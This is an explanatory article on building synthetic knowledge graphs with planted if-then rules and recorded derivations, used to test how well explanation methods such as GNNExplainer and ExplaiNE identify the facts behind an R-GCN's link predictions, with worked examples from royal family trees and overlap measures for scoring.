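# Synthetic knowledge graphs with known explanations: testing explanation methods for graph neural networks

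## What is the true reason for a predicted link?

A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each written as a triple (subject, relation, object). Well-known examples such as Wikidata, DBpedia and Yago are all incomplete. A graph neural network (GNN), a neural network that works on nodes and the links between them, can propose missing facts. It outputs a score for each proposed fact, but no explanation. Since 2019 researchers have developed *explainers*, methods that take a trained network and one of its predictions and return the known facts responsible for that prediction. It is hard to check whether an explainer returns the right facts, because on ordinary data nobody knows which facts those are. One remedy is to build a synthetic knowledge graph. Researchers choose some if-then rules, use them to generate part of the graph, and record which other facts produced each generated fact. They can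 then compare an explainer's output with this record.

### A royal family as a graph

Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue (2021), in *A Simplified Benchmark for Non-ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction*, illustrate the idea with three members of the French royal family. Princess Marie Anne was a daughter of Louis XIV, and Louis XIV was a son of Anne of Austria. Two triples hold this information:

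- (Princess Marie Anne, hasParent, Louis XIV)
- (Louis XIV, hasParent, Anne of Austria)

Each person is a node in the graph, and each triple is an arrow labelled with its relation, here hasParent. The direction of the arrow matters because Anne of Austria is the parent of Louis XIV, not the other way round. Two nodes can have several arrows between them, one for each relation that holds.

Anyone who reads the two triples can add another, (Princess Marie Anne, hasGrandparent, Anne of Austria). If the graph lacks it, finding it is a case of *link prediction*. Formally, the true facts form a set of which the graph contains only a part, and the task is to assign every possible triple a score $f(s, r, o)$ for how likely it is to belong to the full set. A person would get there by a rule:

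$$\text{hasGrandparent}(X, Y) \leftarrow \text{hasParent}(X, P) \wedge \text{hasParent}(P, Y)$$

The condition is to the right of the arrow and the conclusion is to the left. This rule is true by definition. Other rules are usually, but not always, true. *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (Yang, Yih and colleagues, 2014) gives the example that a person born in a city has the nationality of the country where the city lies. A neural link predictor makes predictions by multiplying and adding vectors and matrices, and it contains no explicit rule of either kind.

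### How an R-GCN arrives at a score

The simplest neural link predictors are *embedding models*. An embedding model stores one vector, a list of $d$ numbers, for each entity and another for each relation, and training adjusts these numbers directly. In DistMult, the scoring method that Yang and colleagues introduced, the score of a triple is a sum over the $d$ positions:

$$f(s, r, o) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} e_{s,k} \, w_{r,k} \, e_{o,k}$$

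Here $e_s$ and $e_o$ are the vectors of the subject and object, and $w_r$ is the vector of the relation. With $d = 3$, a subject vector (1, 2, 0), a relation vector (0.5, 1, −1) and an object vector (2, 1, 3) give 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, converts this sum to a probability of about 0.95. Swapping the subject and object leaves every product unchanged, so DistMult gives "Anne of Austria has grandparent Marie Anne" the same score as the true statement.

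Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, kept this scoring formula but changed where the entity vectors come from. Their relational graph convolutional network, or R-GCN, computes the vector of each node from the node's neighbours. Each node starts with an input that does no more than identify it, a vector of zeros with a single 1 in the node's own position. The network then applies one or more layers, and each layer updates every node $i$ as follows:

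$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \phi\Big( W_0 \, h_i + \sum_{r} \sum_{j \in N_r(i)} \frac{W_r \, h_j}{c_{i,r}} \Big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the node's vector before the layer, $h_i^{\text{new}}$ is its vector afterwards, and $N_r(i)$ is the set of its neighbours under relation $r$. Each layer has its own matrices. The layer multiplies the current vector $h_j$ of each neighbour $j$ by a matrix $W_r$, which belongs to the relation $r$ that connects $j$ to $i$. The result is the "message" that $j$ passes to $i$. The layer divides this message by a constant $c_{i,r}$, such as the number of neighbours that $i$ has under that relation, so that a node with many neighbours does not end up with a very large vector. It then adds up the messages from all neighbours under all relations, adds the node's own vector times a matrix $W_0$, and applies $\phi$, a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with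 zero. The layer also uses each relation in reverse, with a separate matrix, so messages travel both with and against the arrows. A graph with hundreds of relations would need hundreds of matrices per layer. To limit the number of parameters, Schlichtkrull and colleagues either compose each relation's matrix from a few shared ones or allow it non-zero entries only in blocks along the diagonal.

In the family example, one layer adds a contribution from Louis XIV to the vector of Marie Anne and, through the reversed hasParent relation, to the vector of Anne of Austria. A second layer carries information from Anne of Austria to Marie Anne. In general, a network with $k$ layers collects information from nodes up to $k$ links away, as Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*. The same sums also include contributions from the king's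 other children, his wife and anyone else near him in the graph. By the time DistMult multiplies the two finished vectors, all these contributions have merged into the same few hundred numbers, which is why an R-GCN needs an explainer.

For every known triple, the training procedure makes one or more false ones by replacing the subject or the object with a random entity, and it adjusts the weights so that the known triple scores higher. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021), a later explanation of the method, describes the R-GCN as extra steps before a traditional link predictor and notes that another scoring function could replace DistMult. On FB15k-237, a standard test set drawn from the Freebase knowledge graph, Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that adding these steps raised the mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the rank at which the correct answer appears)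 from 0.191 for DistMult alone to 0.248.

After training, an embedding model computes scores from its stored vectors alone, while an R-GCN uses the graph as input for every prediction. We can therefore delete a triple from an R-GCN's input and see how the score changes without retraining the model.

### GNNExplainer

Two explainers, both from 2019, recur in tests on synthetic knowledge graphs. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, start from the observation that a prediction depends only on the part of the graph whose messages reach it. They call this part the computation graph, $G_c$. Within it their method looks for a small subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that carries as much information as possible about the prediction $Y$:

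$$\max_{G_S} \; MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

$MI$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and $H$ is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. The trained network does not change during the search, so $H(Y)$ is constant. The search therefore has to minimize the second term by finding the subgraph that makes the network's prediction as certain as possible when it is the only input. A cap on the size of $G_S$ keeps the explanation short, since without one the whole computation graph could serve as the explanation for any prediction.

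Trying all subgraphs is out of the question, since thirty triples already allow more than a billion subsets. GNNExplainer therefore gives each link a weight between 0 and 1 and improves the weights step by step. When the user wants to know why the network predicted the particular outcome $y$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\min_{M} \; -\log P_\Phi\left(Y = y \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M), \; X = X_c\right)$$

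$A_c$ is the table of links in the computation graph, and $X_c$ holds its node features. $M$ is the *mask*, with one adjustable number for each link, and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps these numbers to weights between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each link by its weight, and $P_\Phi$ is the probability that the frozen network $\Phi$ assigns. At the end, the method drops links with low weights and returns the rest. For a predicted link, it learns one mask for each endpoint. In the family example, the ideal weights would be near 1 on the two hasParent triples and near 0 everywhere else.

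Most software versions add two penalties to this objective, according to *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025). One grows with the sum of the weights and favours small explanations. The other pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The paper also analyses the method in a simplified setting, where the network sorts nodes into two classes. There, the best weight for a link is 1 if strengthening the link always raises the network's output for the predicted class, and 0 if strengthening it always lowers that output. A fact that counts against the prediction therefore gets the same low weight as an irrelevant one. The condition behind this result is strict, but it held surprisingly often in the paper's experiments.

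### ExplaiNE

*ExplaiNE* (Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie, 2019) calculates how the probability of a predicted link would change if an existing link became slightly weaker. The method is designed for embedding models and for networks whose links have neither labels nor directions. Its first example is a karate club with 34 members and 78 friendships. For a predicted friendship between members 33 and 24, ExplaiNE ranks member 33's existing friendships. Weakening some of them would lower the probability of the predicted link, and weakening others would raise it.

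Because an embedding model does not consult the graph after training, deleting a link has no effect until someone trains the model again. Doing that for every candidate link is slow. It is also unreliable, because a new round of training may settle on quite different vectors for reasons unconnected with the deleted link. Kang and colleagues calculate the effect of an infinitely small change instead:

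$$\frac{\partial g^*_{ij}}{\partial a_{kl}} = -\nabla_X g_{ij}^{T} \cdot H^{-1} \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_{kl}}$$

The left side is the change in the predicted probability $g^*_{ij}$ of a link between $i$ and $j$ per unit of change in the strength $a_{kl}$ of an existing link between $k$ and $l$. On the right, $F$ is the gradient of the training objective, which is zero at the optimum. Its derivative $\partial F / \partial a_{kl}$ measures how much weakening the existing link would disturb that optimum. Multiplying by $-H^{-1}$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the objective (not an entropy here), gives the change in the vectors that would restore the optimum. The factor $\nabla_X g_{ij}$ converts this into a change in probability. If the result is large and positive, the existing link is a good explanation.

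The exact calculation becomes impractical as networks grow, so Kang and colleagues consider only existing links that touch node $i$ and assume that only $i$'s vector moves. On a network of 2,625 users and films from the MovieLens dataset, these shortcuts cut the time for one explanation from an estimated 1.6 million seconds (about 19 days) to less than a hundredth of a second. On a smaller network of 796 characters from *Game of Thrones*, the shortcut and exact versions always gave the same top-ranked explanation.

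The first shortcut does more harm when the reason for a link is a chain of triples. When the method looks for candidates around Marie Anne, it includes (Princess Marie Anne, hasParent, Louis XIV) but excludes (Louis XIV, hasParent, Anne of Austria) before the ranking begins, because that triple does not touch her node. The method therefore cannot find half of the grandparent rule, however good the derivative is.

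The two explainers also measure different things. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes GNNExplainer's objective as sufficiency, meaning that the chosen facts are enough to produce the prediction. ExplaiNE's derivative is closer to necessity, because it measures how much the prediction's score would fall without a given fact. If the R-GCN could also infer Marie Anne's grandmother from some other fact, the two hasParent triples would still suffice for the prediction, but weakening either of them would hardly change the score. The explainers could then disagree even though each is right by its own standard.

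### Why ordinary data cannot settle the matter

When two explainers disagree about a prediction on Wikidata, Wikidata can't be used to determine which is right, because it contains facts but no record of how a particular trained network used them. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, described the general problem for all kinds of explanation methods: "we do not know which input features are in fact important to a model."

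Kang and colleagues noted the lack of datasets with known explanations for link prediction and used a network of scientific co-authors as a substitute. They assumed that if two people wrote a single paper together, another author of that paper may well have introduced them. ExplaiNE ranked such people highly, doing far better than chance. For film recommendations, the films it offered as explanations overlapped in genre with the recommended film much more than random picks did. Both assumptions are sensible, though Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the one about introductions will not always be true. A good result shows that the explanations make sense, but leaves open whether the embedding depended on those links. A test by Ying and colleagues on molecules that cause genetic mutations has the same limitation. GNNExplainer picked out two chemical groups already known to be mutagenic, which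 is encouraging, but a network can also classify the molecules by some other feature that happens to occur with those groups.

An alternative that needs no outside information is to keep only the facts that the explainer returned, run the network again, and check whether the prediction stays the same. This does test the network, but it favours GNNExplainer, which searches for its answer by optimising nearly the same quantity. This may be why published comparisons of explainers disagree with each other. He, Mishne and colleagues call the state of the art unclear and point out that simple gradient methods often beat more elaborate ones.

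Synthetic knowledge graphs grew out of earlier tests with planted shapes. In 2019 Ying and colleagues took a random graph of 300 nodes, attached 80 five-node "houses" at random places, and added some extra links across the whole graph. They trained a GNN to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. Since they had built the houses, they could treat the links of a house as the correct explanation for its nodes, and they scored each explainer by how far it ranked those links above the others. Variants used six-node rings or three-by-three grids attached to a tree. Across all four datasets their GNNExplainer beat the alternatives by 17.1% on average, but the experimenters had helped it by setting its size limit to the true size of the planted shape. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which introduced its own graph generator,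 found that existing explainers fail on graphs where the correct explanation is larger. None of these shapes had labelled relations. In 2021 Halliwell and colleagues noted that nobody had yet tried GNNExplainer on link prediction in knowledge graphs. They replaced the planted shape with a planted rule and used reasoning software to trace which triples satisfied the rule.

### Two things a true reason can be

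For the link between Marie Anne and Anne of Austria, such software records the two hasParent triples. They are the true reason in the sense that, given these two facts and the meaning of "grandparent", the link must be true. This kind of reason is a property of the data and would be the same if nobody had trained a network on the graph.

"The true reason" can also mean the facts that the network relied on when it gave the link a high score. These may or may not be the same two triples. If the graph already lists Anne of Austria as grandparent of another child of Louis XIV, the network could score the link highly because Marie Anne's vector resembles that child's. The prediction would still be correct, but it would be based on different facts. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that, for neural networks in general, even perfect accuracy on a dataset does not guarantee that a model has learned the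 process that produced the labels.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named this distinction in the title of their paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They studied Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a prediction among its inputs, and held that the right choice depends on the application. A different choice worked better in each of their two cases, credit scoring and biological discovery. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) argues that an explanation must reflect the model's behaviour, even where the model has learned patterns that differ from human labels. By contrast, the method in *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates the importance of inputs from data and predictions, without access to the model, so it can only be true to the data.

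*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) defines an explanation as *faithful* if it reflects the reasoning the model followed. An explanation is *plausible* if it looks right to a person, whatever the model did. The recorded triples for a grandparent link are about as plausible as an explanation can be, but they are faithful only if the R-GCN used them. When an explainer returns something else, it may have failed, or it may have correctly explained a network that never learned the rule. In *Evaluating Explanations of Relational Graph Convolutional Network Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, Halliwell (2022) had still to answer whether a bad explanation is the fault of the explanation method or of an embedding that captured too little.

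## How is a knowledge graph built so that each link has a known reason?

A synthetic knowledge graph is useful for testing explainers only if researchers can trust its record of correct explanations. Building the graph and the record together takes six steps:

1. Choose the base facts, a set of triples to take as given.
2. Write the planted rules.
3. Search the graph for every set of triples that satisfies the "if" part of a rule. Each time, record those triples, and add the triple in the "then" part unless the graph already contains it.
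4. Repeat step 3, using the newly added triples as well, until a full round adds nothing.
5. Count the recorded derivations of each link. If a link has more than one, either remove the link or keep the whole list.
6. Divide the triples into a training set and a test set, keeping the derivation of every test link in the training graph.

Existing software handles steps 3 and 4. Steps 5 and 6 are easier to get wrong, and published datasets differ in how they treat them.

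### Horn clauses and forward chaining

Halliwell and colleagues write their rules as strict Horn clauses. Such a clause has the form

$$\neg l_1 \vee \dots \vee \neg l_n \vee l_c$$

where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". Each $l$ is a triple with variables in place of entities, such as hasParent(X, P), and exactly one of them, $l_c$, has no "not" in front of it. The clause is true if at least one of $l_1, \dots, l_n$ is false or if $l_c$ is true. That is another way of writing "if $l_1, \dots, l_n$ all hold, then $l_c$ holds". The grandparent rule becomes

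$$\neg\text{hasParent}(X, P) \vee \neg\text{hasParent}(P, Y) \vee \text{hasGrandparent}(X, Y)$$

for all X, P and Y. Logicians call the conditions of a rule its *body* and the conclusion its *head*.

Horn clauses cannot express many sensible statements. For example, "Every monarch either had a predecessor or founded a kingdom" is not a Horn clause, because its conclusion has two alternatives. The restriction is useful because each application of a rule yields one definite triple, and that triple never makes an earlier conclusion false. The final graph is therefore the same whatever order the rules run in.

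Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion*, give a formal definition of steps 3 and 4. Let $K$ be the graph and $r$ a rule with body $B_1, \dots, B_n$ and head $H$. A substitution $\sigma$ replaces every variable with an entity. Leaving aside conditions that two entities must differ, one application of the rule produces the set

$$T_r(K) = \{\sigma(H) : \sigma(B_1), \dots, \sigma(B_n) \in K\}$$

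For a whole set of rules $R$, $T_R(K)$ collects the results of all of them. *Forward chaining* then builds a series of growing graphs:

$$K_0 = K, \qquad K_{i+1} = K_i \cup T_R(K_i)$$

The series must eventually stop growing because the rules introduce no new entities, and $n$ entities and $m$ relations allow at most $n^2 m$ different triples. Every variable in a rule's head must also occur in its body, since otherwise the rule would not determine which entities the new triple connects.

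The formula for $T_r(K)$ gives the conclusions without the substitutions that led to them. That is enough for making a graph more complete, but an explanation benchmark also needs the substitutions, because the triples $\sigma(B_1), \dots, \sigma(B_n)$ are the derivation. Halliwell and colleagues therefore use an open-source reasoner that can trace rules. Whenever it finds triples $T_1, \dots, T_n$ that satisfy the body of a rule, it adds the concluding triple $T_c$ and stores the entry $T_c \leftarrow (T_1, \dots, T_n)$.

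### A worked example

Eight triples about the ancestors of Louis XIV's eldest son, known as the Grand Dauphin, are enough to run the procedure by hand:

1. (Grand Dauphin, hasParent, Louis XIV)
2. (Grand Dauphin, hasParent, Maria Theresa)
3. (Louis XIV, hasParent, Louis XIII)
4. (Louis XIV, hasParent, Anne of Austria)
5. (Maria Theresa, hasParent, Philip IV)
6. (Maria Theresa, hasParent, Elisabeth of France)
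7. (Anne of Austria, hasParent, Philip III)
8. (Philip IV, hasParent, Philip III)

For each triple, the reasoner looks for others that begin where it ends. Triple 1 ends at Louis XIV, and triples 3 and 4 begin there, so the grandparent rule applies twice. Triple 2 combines with 5 and 6 in the same way, triple 4 combines with 7, and triple 5 with 8. Triples 3, 6, 7 and 8 end at people whose parents are not in the graph, so they lead no further. The first round adds six links:

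| Derived link | Derivation |
|---|---|
| (Grand Dauphin, hasGrandparent, Louis XIII) | 1 and 3 |
| (Grand Dauphin, hasGrandparent, Anne of Austria) | 1 and 4 |
| (Grand Dauphin, hasGrandparent, Philip IV) | 2 and 5 |
| (Grand Dauphin, hasGrandparent, Elisabeth of France) | 2 and 6 |
| (Louis XIV, hasGrandparent, Philip III) | 4 and 7 |
| (Maria Theresa, hasGrandparent, Philip III) | 5 and 8 |

A second round adds nothing, because no rule has hasGrandparent in its body. That changes if the builder plants another rule:

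$$\text{hasGreatGrandparent}(X, Y) \leftarrow \text{hasParent}(X, P) \wedge \text{hasGrandparent}(P, Y)$$

This rule cannot apply in the first round, when the graph contains no hasGrandparent links. In the second round, triple 1 and the new link from Louis XIV to Philip III give (Grand Dauphin, hasGreatGrandparent, Philip III). Triple 2 and the new link from Maria Theresa to Philip III give the same link. Louis XIV and Maria Theresa were first cousins, so Philip III was their son's great-grandfather on both sides.

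### Links with more than one derivation

Each of the six hasGrandparent links in the table has a single derivation, but only because nobody in this graph is a child of siblings. The parents of Ptolemy V of Egypt, Ptolemy IV and Arsinoe III, were brother and sister, and Berenice II was their mother. From four hasParent triples for this family, the grandparent rule derives (Ptolemy V, hasGrandparent, Berenice II) twice, once through his father and once through his mother. A child of half-siblings would also have two derivations for the link to the shared grandparent.

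If the record contains only the route through the father, an explainer that returns the two triples on the mother's side gives a correct reason, but that reason shares no triples with the recorded one.

A log with one derivation per link does not prove that the graph contains only one. If a reasoner skips any conclusion that is already in the graph, it will record whichever route it happens to find first and miss the other. A separate count is safer, and for chain rules it is simple. Let $A$ be a table with a row and a column for each person, in which $A_{XY}$ is 1 if the graph contains (X, hasParent, Y) and 0 otherwise. The number of derivations of (X, hasGrandparent, Y) is then

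$$(A^2)_{XY} = \sum_{P} A_{XP} \, A_{PY}$$

since each parent P who connects X to Y adds 1 to the sum. For Ptolemy V and Berenice II the result is 2. Any entry above 1 marks an ambiguous link.

The builder can drop ambiguous links from the set that explainers must explain. This loses some data but leaves the rest of the record intact. Deleting a base fact to remove one of the routes is riskier. In the French example, deleting triple 8 would leave the Grand Dauphin with one route to Philip III, but it would also remove the only reason for the link between Maria Theresa and her grandfather. A third option is to record every derivation, as Halliwell did for a later dataset with six family relations.

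Another kind of ambiguity arises when one rule uses links derived by another. One explanation of the great-grandparent link consists of triple 1 and the derived link (Louis XIV, hasGrandparent, Philip III). Replacing the derived link with the triples it was derived from gives a different explanation, triples 1, 4 and 7. Both are logically sufficient, so the builder has to decide which one counts. The problem does not arise if the conditions of every chain rule are base facts.

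A link's reason is unique only relative to the list of planted rules. If a graph lists the marriage of Louis XIII and Anne of Austria and names Louis as someone's grandfather, Anne is very probably that person's grandmother. No planted rule in this example covers that inference, so it would never appear in the log, but a network trained on many families could learn it.

### Keeping the evidence in the training graph

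In ordinary link prediction, researchers split the triples at random. A random split works badly here because an explainer can only return triples that are in the network's input graph. If the split keeps 80% of all triples for training, the single triple that explains a marriage in the test set is in the training graph 80% of the time. A grandparent link depends on two hasParent triples, and the chance that both are in the training graph is about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. For the other 36% or so of grandparent links in the test set, no explainer could return the full recorded reason.

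Liu and colleagues avoid this by putting all the base facts, which make up the original graph $K$, into the training set. For each rule, they then sample the new triples $T_r(K) \setminus K$ and divide the sample between training, validation and test sets in the ratio 8:1:1. The same triple can follow from several rules, so they also remove from the test set any triple that is already in the training or validation set. Because they apply the rules to $K$ only once, every condition that a derived link depends on is a base fact and is therefore in the training set. Full forward chaining would not guarantee this. In the French example, the link between Louis XIV and Philip III could end up in the test set, leaving half of a great-grandparent explanation missing from the training set.

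Most of the derived links go into the training set because a network also needs examples that include both the rule's conditions and its conclusion. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the rule that a colleague of a colleague is a colleague. The training set contains one complete example, with links from Alex to Bob, from Bob to John and from Alex to John. It also contains the links from Ada to Eve and from Eve to Lucy, while the link from Ada to Lucy is in the test set. According to Liu and colleagues, an earlier benchmark called InferWiki put all the conclusions into the test set, so its training data contains many conditions without the conclusions that follow from them.

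### Royalty-20k and Royalty-30k

Halliwell and colleagues used this approach to build two datasets in 2021. The base facts concern real people. *Linked Data Ground Truth for Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explanations*, a further 2021 paper by the same three researchers, describes them as linked data, meaning data that people publish on the web as triples. Only the derived links are artificial, and even these are true statements about real families. The datasets use three kinds of rule:

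- A symmetric rule covers marriage: hasSpouse(X, Y) ← hasSpouse(Y, X).
- Two inverse rules cover succession to a throne: hasSuccessor(X, Y) ← hasPredecessor(Y, X), and the same with the two relations exchanged.
- A chain rule, the one in the worked example, covers grandparents.

Royalty-20k combines marriage with succession, and Royalty-30k combines marriage with ancestry:

| Dataset | Relation | Triples | Generated by rules | Triples per explanation |
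|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty-20k | hasSpouse | 7,526 | 3,763 | 1 |
| | hasSuccessor | 6,277 | 2,003 | 1 |
| | hasPredecessor | 6,277 | 2,159 | 1 |
| | All | 20,080 | 7,924 | |
| Royalty-30k | hasSpouse | 7,526 | 3,763 | 1 |
| | hasGrandparent | 7,736 | 7,736 | 2 |
| | hasParent | 15,472 | 0 | none |
| | All | 30,734 | 11,499 | |

The three generated counts for Royalty-20k actually add up to 7,925. Royalty-20k has 8,861 entities and Royalty-30k has 11,483. In both datasets, the rules generated a little under 40% of the triples.

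Exactly half of the hasSpouse triples are rule-generated, which is consistent with a source that listed each marriage in one direction and a reasoner that added the other. Of the 6,277 pairs of consecutive rulers, the rules generated the hasSuccessor triple for 2,003 and the hasPredecessor triple for 2,159. For the remaining 2,115 pairs, about a third, the source must already have contained both triples. Although the rules generated neither triple in these pairs, each can still explain the other, because Halliwell and colleagues use hasSuccessor triples to explain hasPredecessor triples and vice versa.

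The number of hasParent triples, 15,472, is exactly twice the number of hasGrandparent triples. This would be a strange coincidence in a normal family tree, where derivations share triples. In the worked example, six derivations of two triples each use only eight different triples, because some, such as (Grand Dauphin, hasParent, Louis XIV), appear in two derivations. Either the hasParent triples in Royalty-30k were selected so that no two derivations overlap, or the table counts a triple once for every explanation it belongs to, in which case the graph has fewer distinct facts than its name suggests. Halliwell and colleagues do not comment on the ratio.

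The two datasets are meant to be unambiguous. Halliwell and colleagues define a ground-truth explanation as "a single justification for an entailment", meaning a fact that must be true given the other facts and the rules. They say they designed each rule to give exactly one explanation for each triple in the training and test sets. This cannot hold for the hasParent triples, because no rule produces them. *Linked Data Ground Truth* more carefully claims a set of explaining triples only for each "predictable" triple.

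Halliwell and colleagues seem to have ensured that each link has only one explanation mostly through their choice of relations. They point out that a ruler's predecessor is often also a parent, so a hasParent triple could count as a second explanation for a hasPredecessor link. In the published datasets these two relations never occur together, as Royalty-20k has no hasParent triples and Royalty-30k has no succession triples. The form of the symmetric and inverse rules then allows only one explanation per link. For example, the only triple that can satisfy the body of the marriage rule for a given couple is the same marriage in the other direction.

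The chain rule does not guarantee that each link has only one derivation. A grandparent link has one derivation if exactly one parent connects the two people, which depends on who married whom. Halliwell and colleagues do not describe counting derivations or removing children whose parents are siblings, nor do they explain how they divided the data into training and test sets. Marriages between siblings are rare even among royalty, so any ambiguous links are probably few. Still, anyone using Royalty-30k would do well to run the count described above before relying on its hasGrandparent explanations.

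### LogInfer

Liu and colleagues built the LogInfer benchmarks to test whether link predictors can learn rules at all. They too start from existing graphs, but they make up the rules, beginning with seven patterns that don't specify the relations. Three are the symmetric, inverse and chain patterns of the Royalty datasets (they call the chain pattern "composition"). The simplest of the others is hierarchy, in which one relation implies another between the same two entities. The most complicated is the diamond, which has four relations in its body, connecting four different entities in a ring.

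A program fills in each pattern with relations from the graph and keeps the rules whose conditions the graph satisfies most often. When the relation in the head does not occur in the body, the program picks it at random. This can produce rules such as "if X speaks Y, then X is located in Y". Liu and colleagues accept such nonsensical rules because they want to test whether a system can learn a pattern regardless of its meaning. These rules are also useful for explanation research because nobody would expect speaking a language to imply being located in it, and the only evidence for the rule in the data is the links that it generated.

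One version uses the 310,116 Freebase triples behind the standard FB15k-237 dataset. 200 composition rules were generated from these triples, and up to 200 new triples were sampled for each rule. The training set has 341,829 triples and the test set has 3,966. Other versions use WordNet, a database of English words, or an artificial dataset about universities with 107 ready-made rules. There are 37 benchmarks altogether.

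Unlike the Royalty datasets, LogInfer also includes carefully chosen false triples. For example, X is the mother of Y if X is a parent of Y and gave birth to Y. A network could ignore the second condition of this rule and predict that every parent is a mother. False training examples are usually made by replacing the subject or object with a random entity. These would seldom expose the error, because a random person is unlikely to be a parent of Y. For rules with several conditions, one of LogInfer's three methods therefore deletes one or more conditions, applies the shortened rule to the graph, and uses its wrong conclusions as false examples. Here they would be fathers labelled as mothers, which a network can learn to reject only by taking the second condition into account.

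LogInfer guarantees that each derived test link has a derivation in the training graph, but it does not record the derivations, at least as Liu and colleagues describe it. Anyone with the graph and the rules can recover a derivation by searching for triples that satisfy the rule's body. A link may well have several derivations, because Freebase has many densely connected entities and a composition rule can link the same two entities through many different intermediate ones. A rule's head can also use a relation already in Freebase, so that some of that relation's triples follow from a planted rule and others are ordinary facts with no derivation.

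### Generating the whole graph from rules

LogInfer and the Royalty datasets both need a graph to start from. The generator in *Generating Random Knowledge Graphs from Rules* (Glaser, 2024), a University of Stuttgart thesis, needs only the rules and two target numbers for each. The *body support* of a rule is the number of pairs (X, Y) for which its conditions hold. The *support* is the number of those pairs for which the conclusion is also in the graph. The *confidence* is the support divided by the body support. In the eight-triple French example, the grandparent rule has a body support of 6. If the graph contained only three of the six hasGrandparent links, the support would be 3 and the confidence 0.5. Glaser wants to allow confidence below 1 because real graphs are incomplete and sometimes contradictory.

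The generator looks for a graph $G$ that minimises

$$\ell(G) = \sum_{i} \left[ \left( \frac{b_i^* - b_i}{b_i^*} \right)^2 + \left( \frac{s_i^*}{b_i^*} - \frac{s_i}{b_i} \right)^2 \right]$$

where $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the body support and support of rule $i$ in the graph, and $b_i^*$ and $s_i^*$ are the targets. The first term penalises a wrong body support and the second a wrong confidence.

Adding triples for one rule can move another rule away from its targets. In one of Glaser's examples, the two rules are q(X, Y) ← p(X, Y) and r(Y, X) ← p(X, Y). The target body support is 2 for both rules, and the target supports are 1 and 2, respectively. The program first creates two p links for each rule. But each p link satisfies the conditions of both rules, so both have a body support of 4, and the loss is 37/16. The program then tries adding or removing random links, one at a time, and keeps the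 changes that lower the loss. Adding a suitable q link raises the first rule's support from 1 to 2, which is above its target, but also raises its confidence from 1/4 to the target of 1/2, and the loss falls to 9/4. Glaser calls this method hill climbing. A greedy alternative satisfies one rule after another and creates new nodes each time it needs another set of triples that meets a rule's conditions. The best results came from running the greedy method first and then improving its graph by hill climbing.

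The output graph roughly matches the target numbers but has no record of derivations. The published code, *Knowledge Graph Generator* (2025), has the same purpose. Adding a log would not be enough to turn it into an explanation benchmark, because body support counts pairs of entities and ignores the number of routes between them. Ptolemy V and Berenice II would count once, however many routes connect them. The random changes are also a problem, because when the program removes a surplus p link, the q link that followed from it can remain without a reason. When Glaser ran AMIE, a program that searches graphs for rules, on the generated graphs, it found many rules that nobody had planted. A network could learn those rules too, and a log of planted rules would not include them.

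*IntelliGraphs* (Thanapalasingam, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) uses rules for a different purpose. Its task is to generate small graphs that make sense as a whole, and three of its five datasets are synthetic. In one of these, each graph is a route through four Dutch cities, chosen from a list of 49. The route must be continuous, visit no city twice, and use a train, a car and a bicycle for one leg each. The generator starts in a random city and adds one leg at a time, checking the rules at every step. It produces about 1,000 graphs per second across the synthetic datasets, and a separate program confirms that each finished graph obeys all the rules. The route dataset has 60,000 graphs for training and 20,000 each for validation and testing.

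These rules restrict which triples can occur together, but they seldom imply a particular triple. Given the first two legs of a route, the third must start where the second ended and use the remaining means of transport, but it can lead to any of the 46 cities not yet visited. If a network predicts that the third leg leads to The Hague, no triples in the graph imply this. The checking program can confirm that the route is allowed, but there is no derivation to record or to score an explainer's answer against.

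## How is an explanation scored against the known reason?

On a graph with recorded derivations, an explainer's answer and the correct answer are both sets of triples, so the score measures how much the two sets overlap. There are several ways to measure overlap, and they can rank explainers differently, as they did in the first comparison on the Royalty datasets. Some of the scores published in that comparison are also inconsistent with each other.

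### Measures for sets of triples

Let $T$ be the ground-truth explanation of a link and $E$ the set of triples that the explainer returns. *Precision* is the share of the returned triples that are correct. *Recall* is the share of the correct triples that the explainer returned:

$$P = \frac{|E \cap T|}{|E|}, \qquad R = \frac{|E \cap T|}{|T|}$$

Either is easy to inflate on its own. Returning the whole graph guarantees a recall of 1, and returning only the single most certain triple will often give a precision of 1. Two common measures therefore combine them. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

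$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2\,|E \cap T|}{|E| + |T|}$$

*Jaccard similarity* divides the number of triples in both sets by the number in at least one of them:

$$J = \frac{|E \cap T|}{|E \cup T|}$$

All four measures run from 0 to 1. The link between Marie Anne and Anne of Austria has a ground truth of two hasParent triples, and five possible answers would score as follows:

| Explainer's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
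|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the two correct triples | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One correct triple and nothing else | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| One correct triple and one wrong one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Twenty triples, including both correct ones | 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
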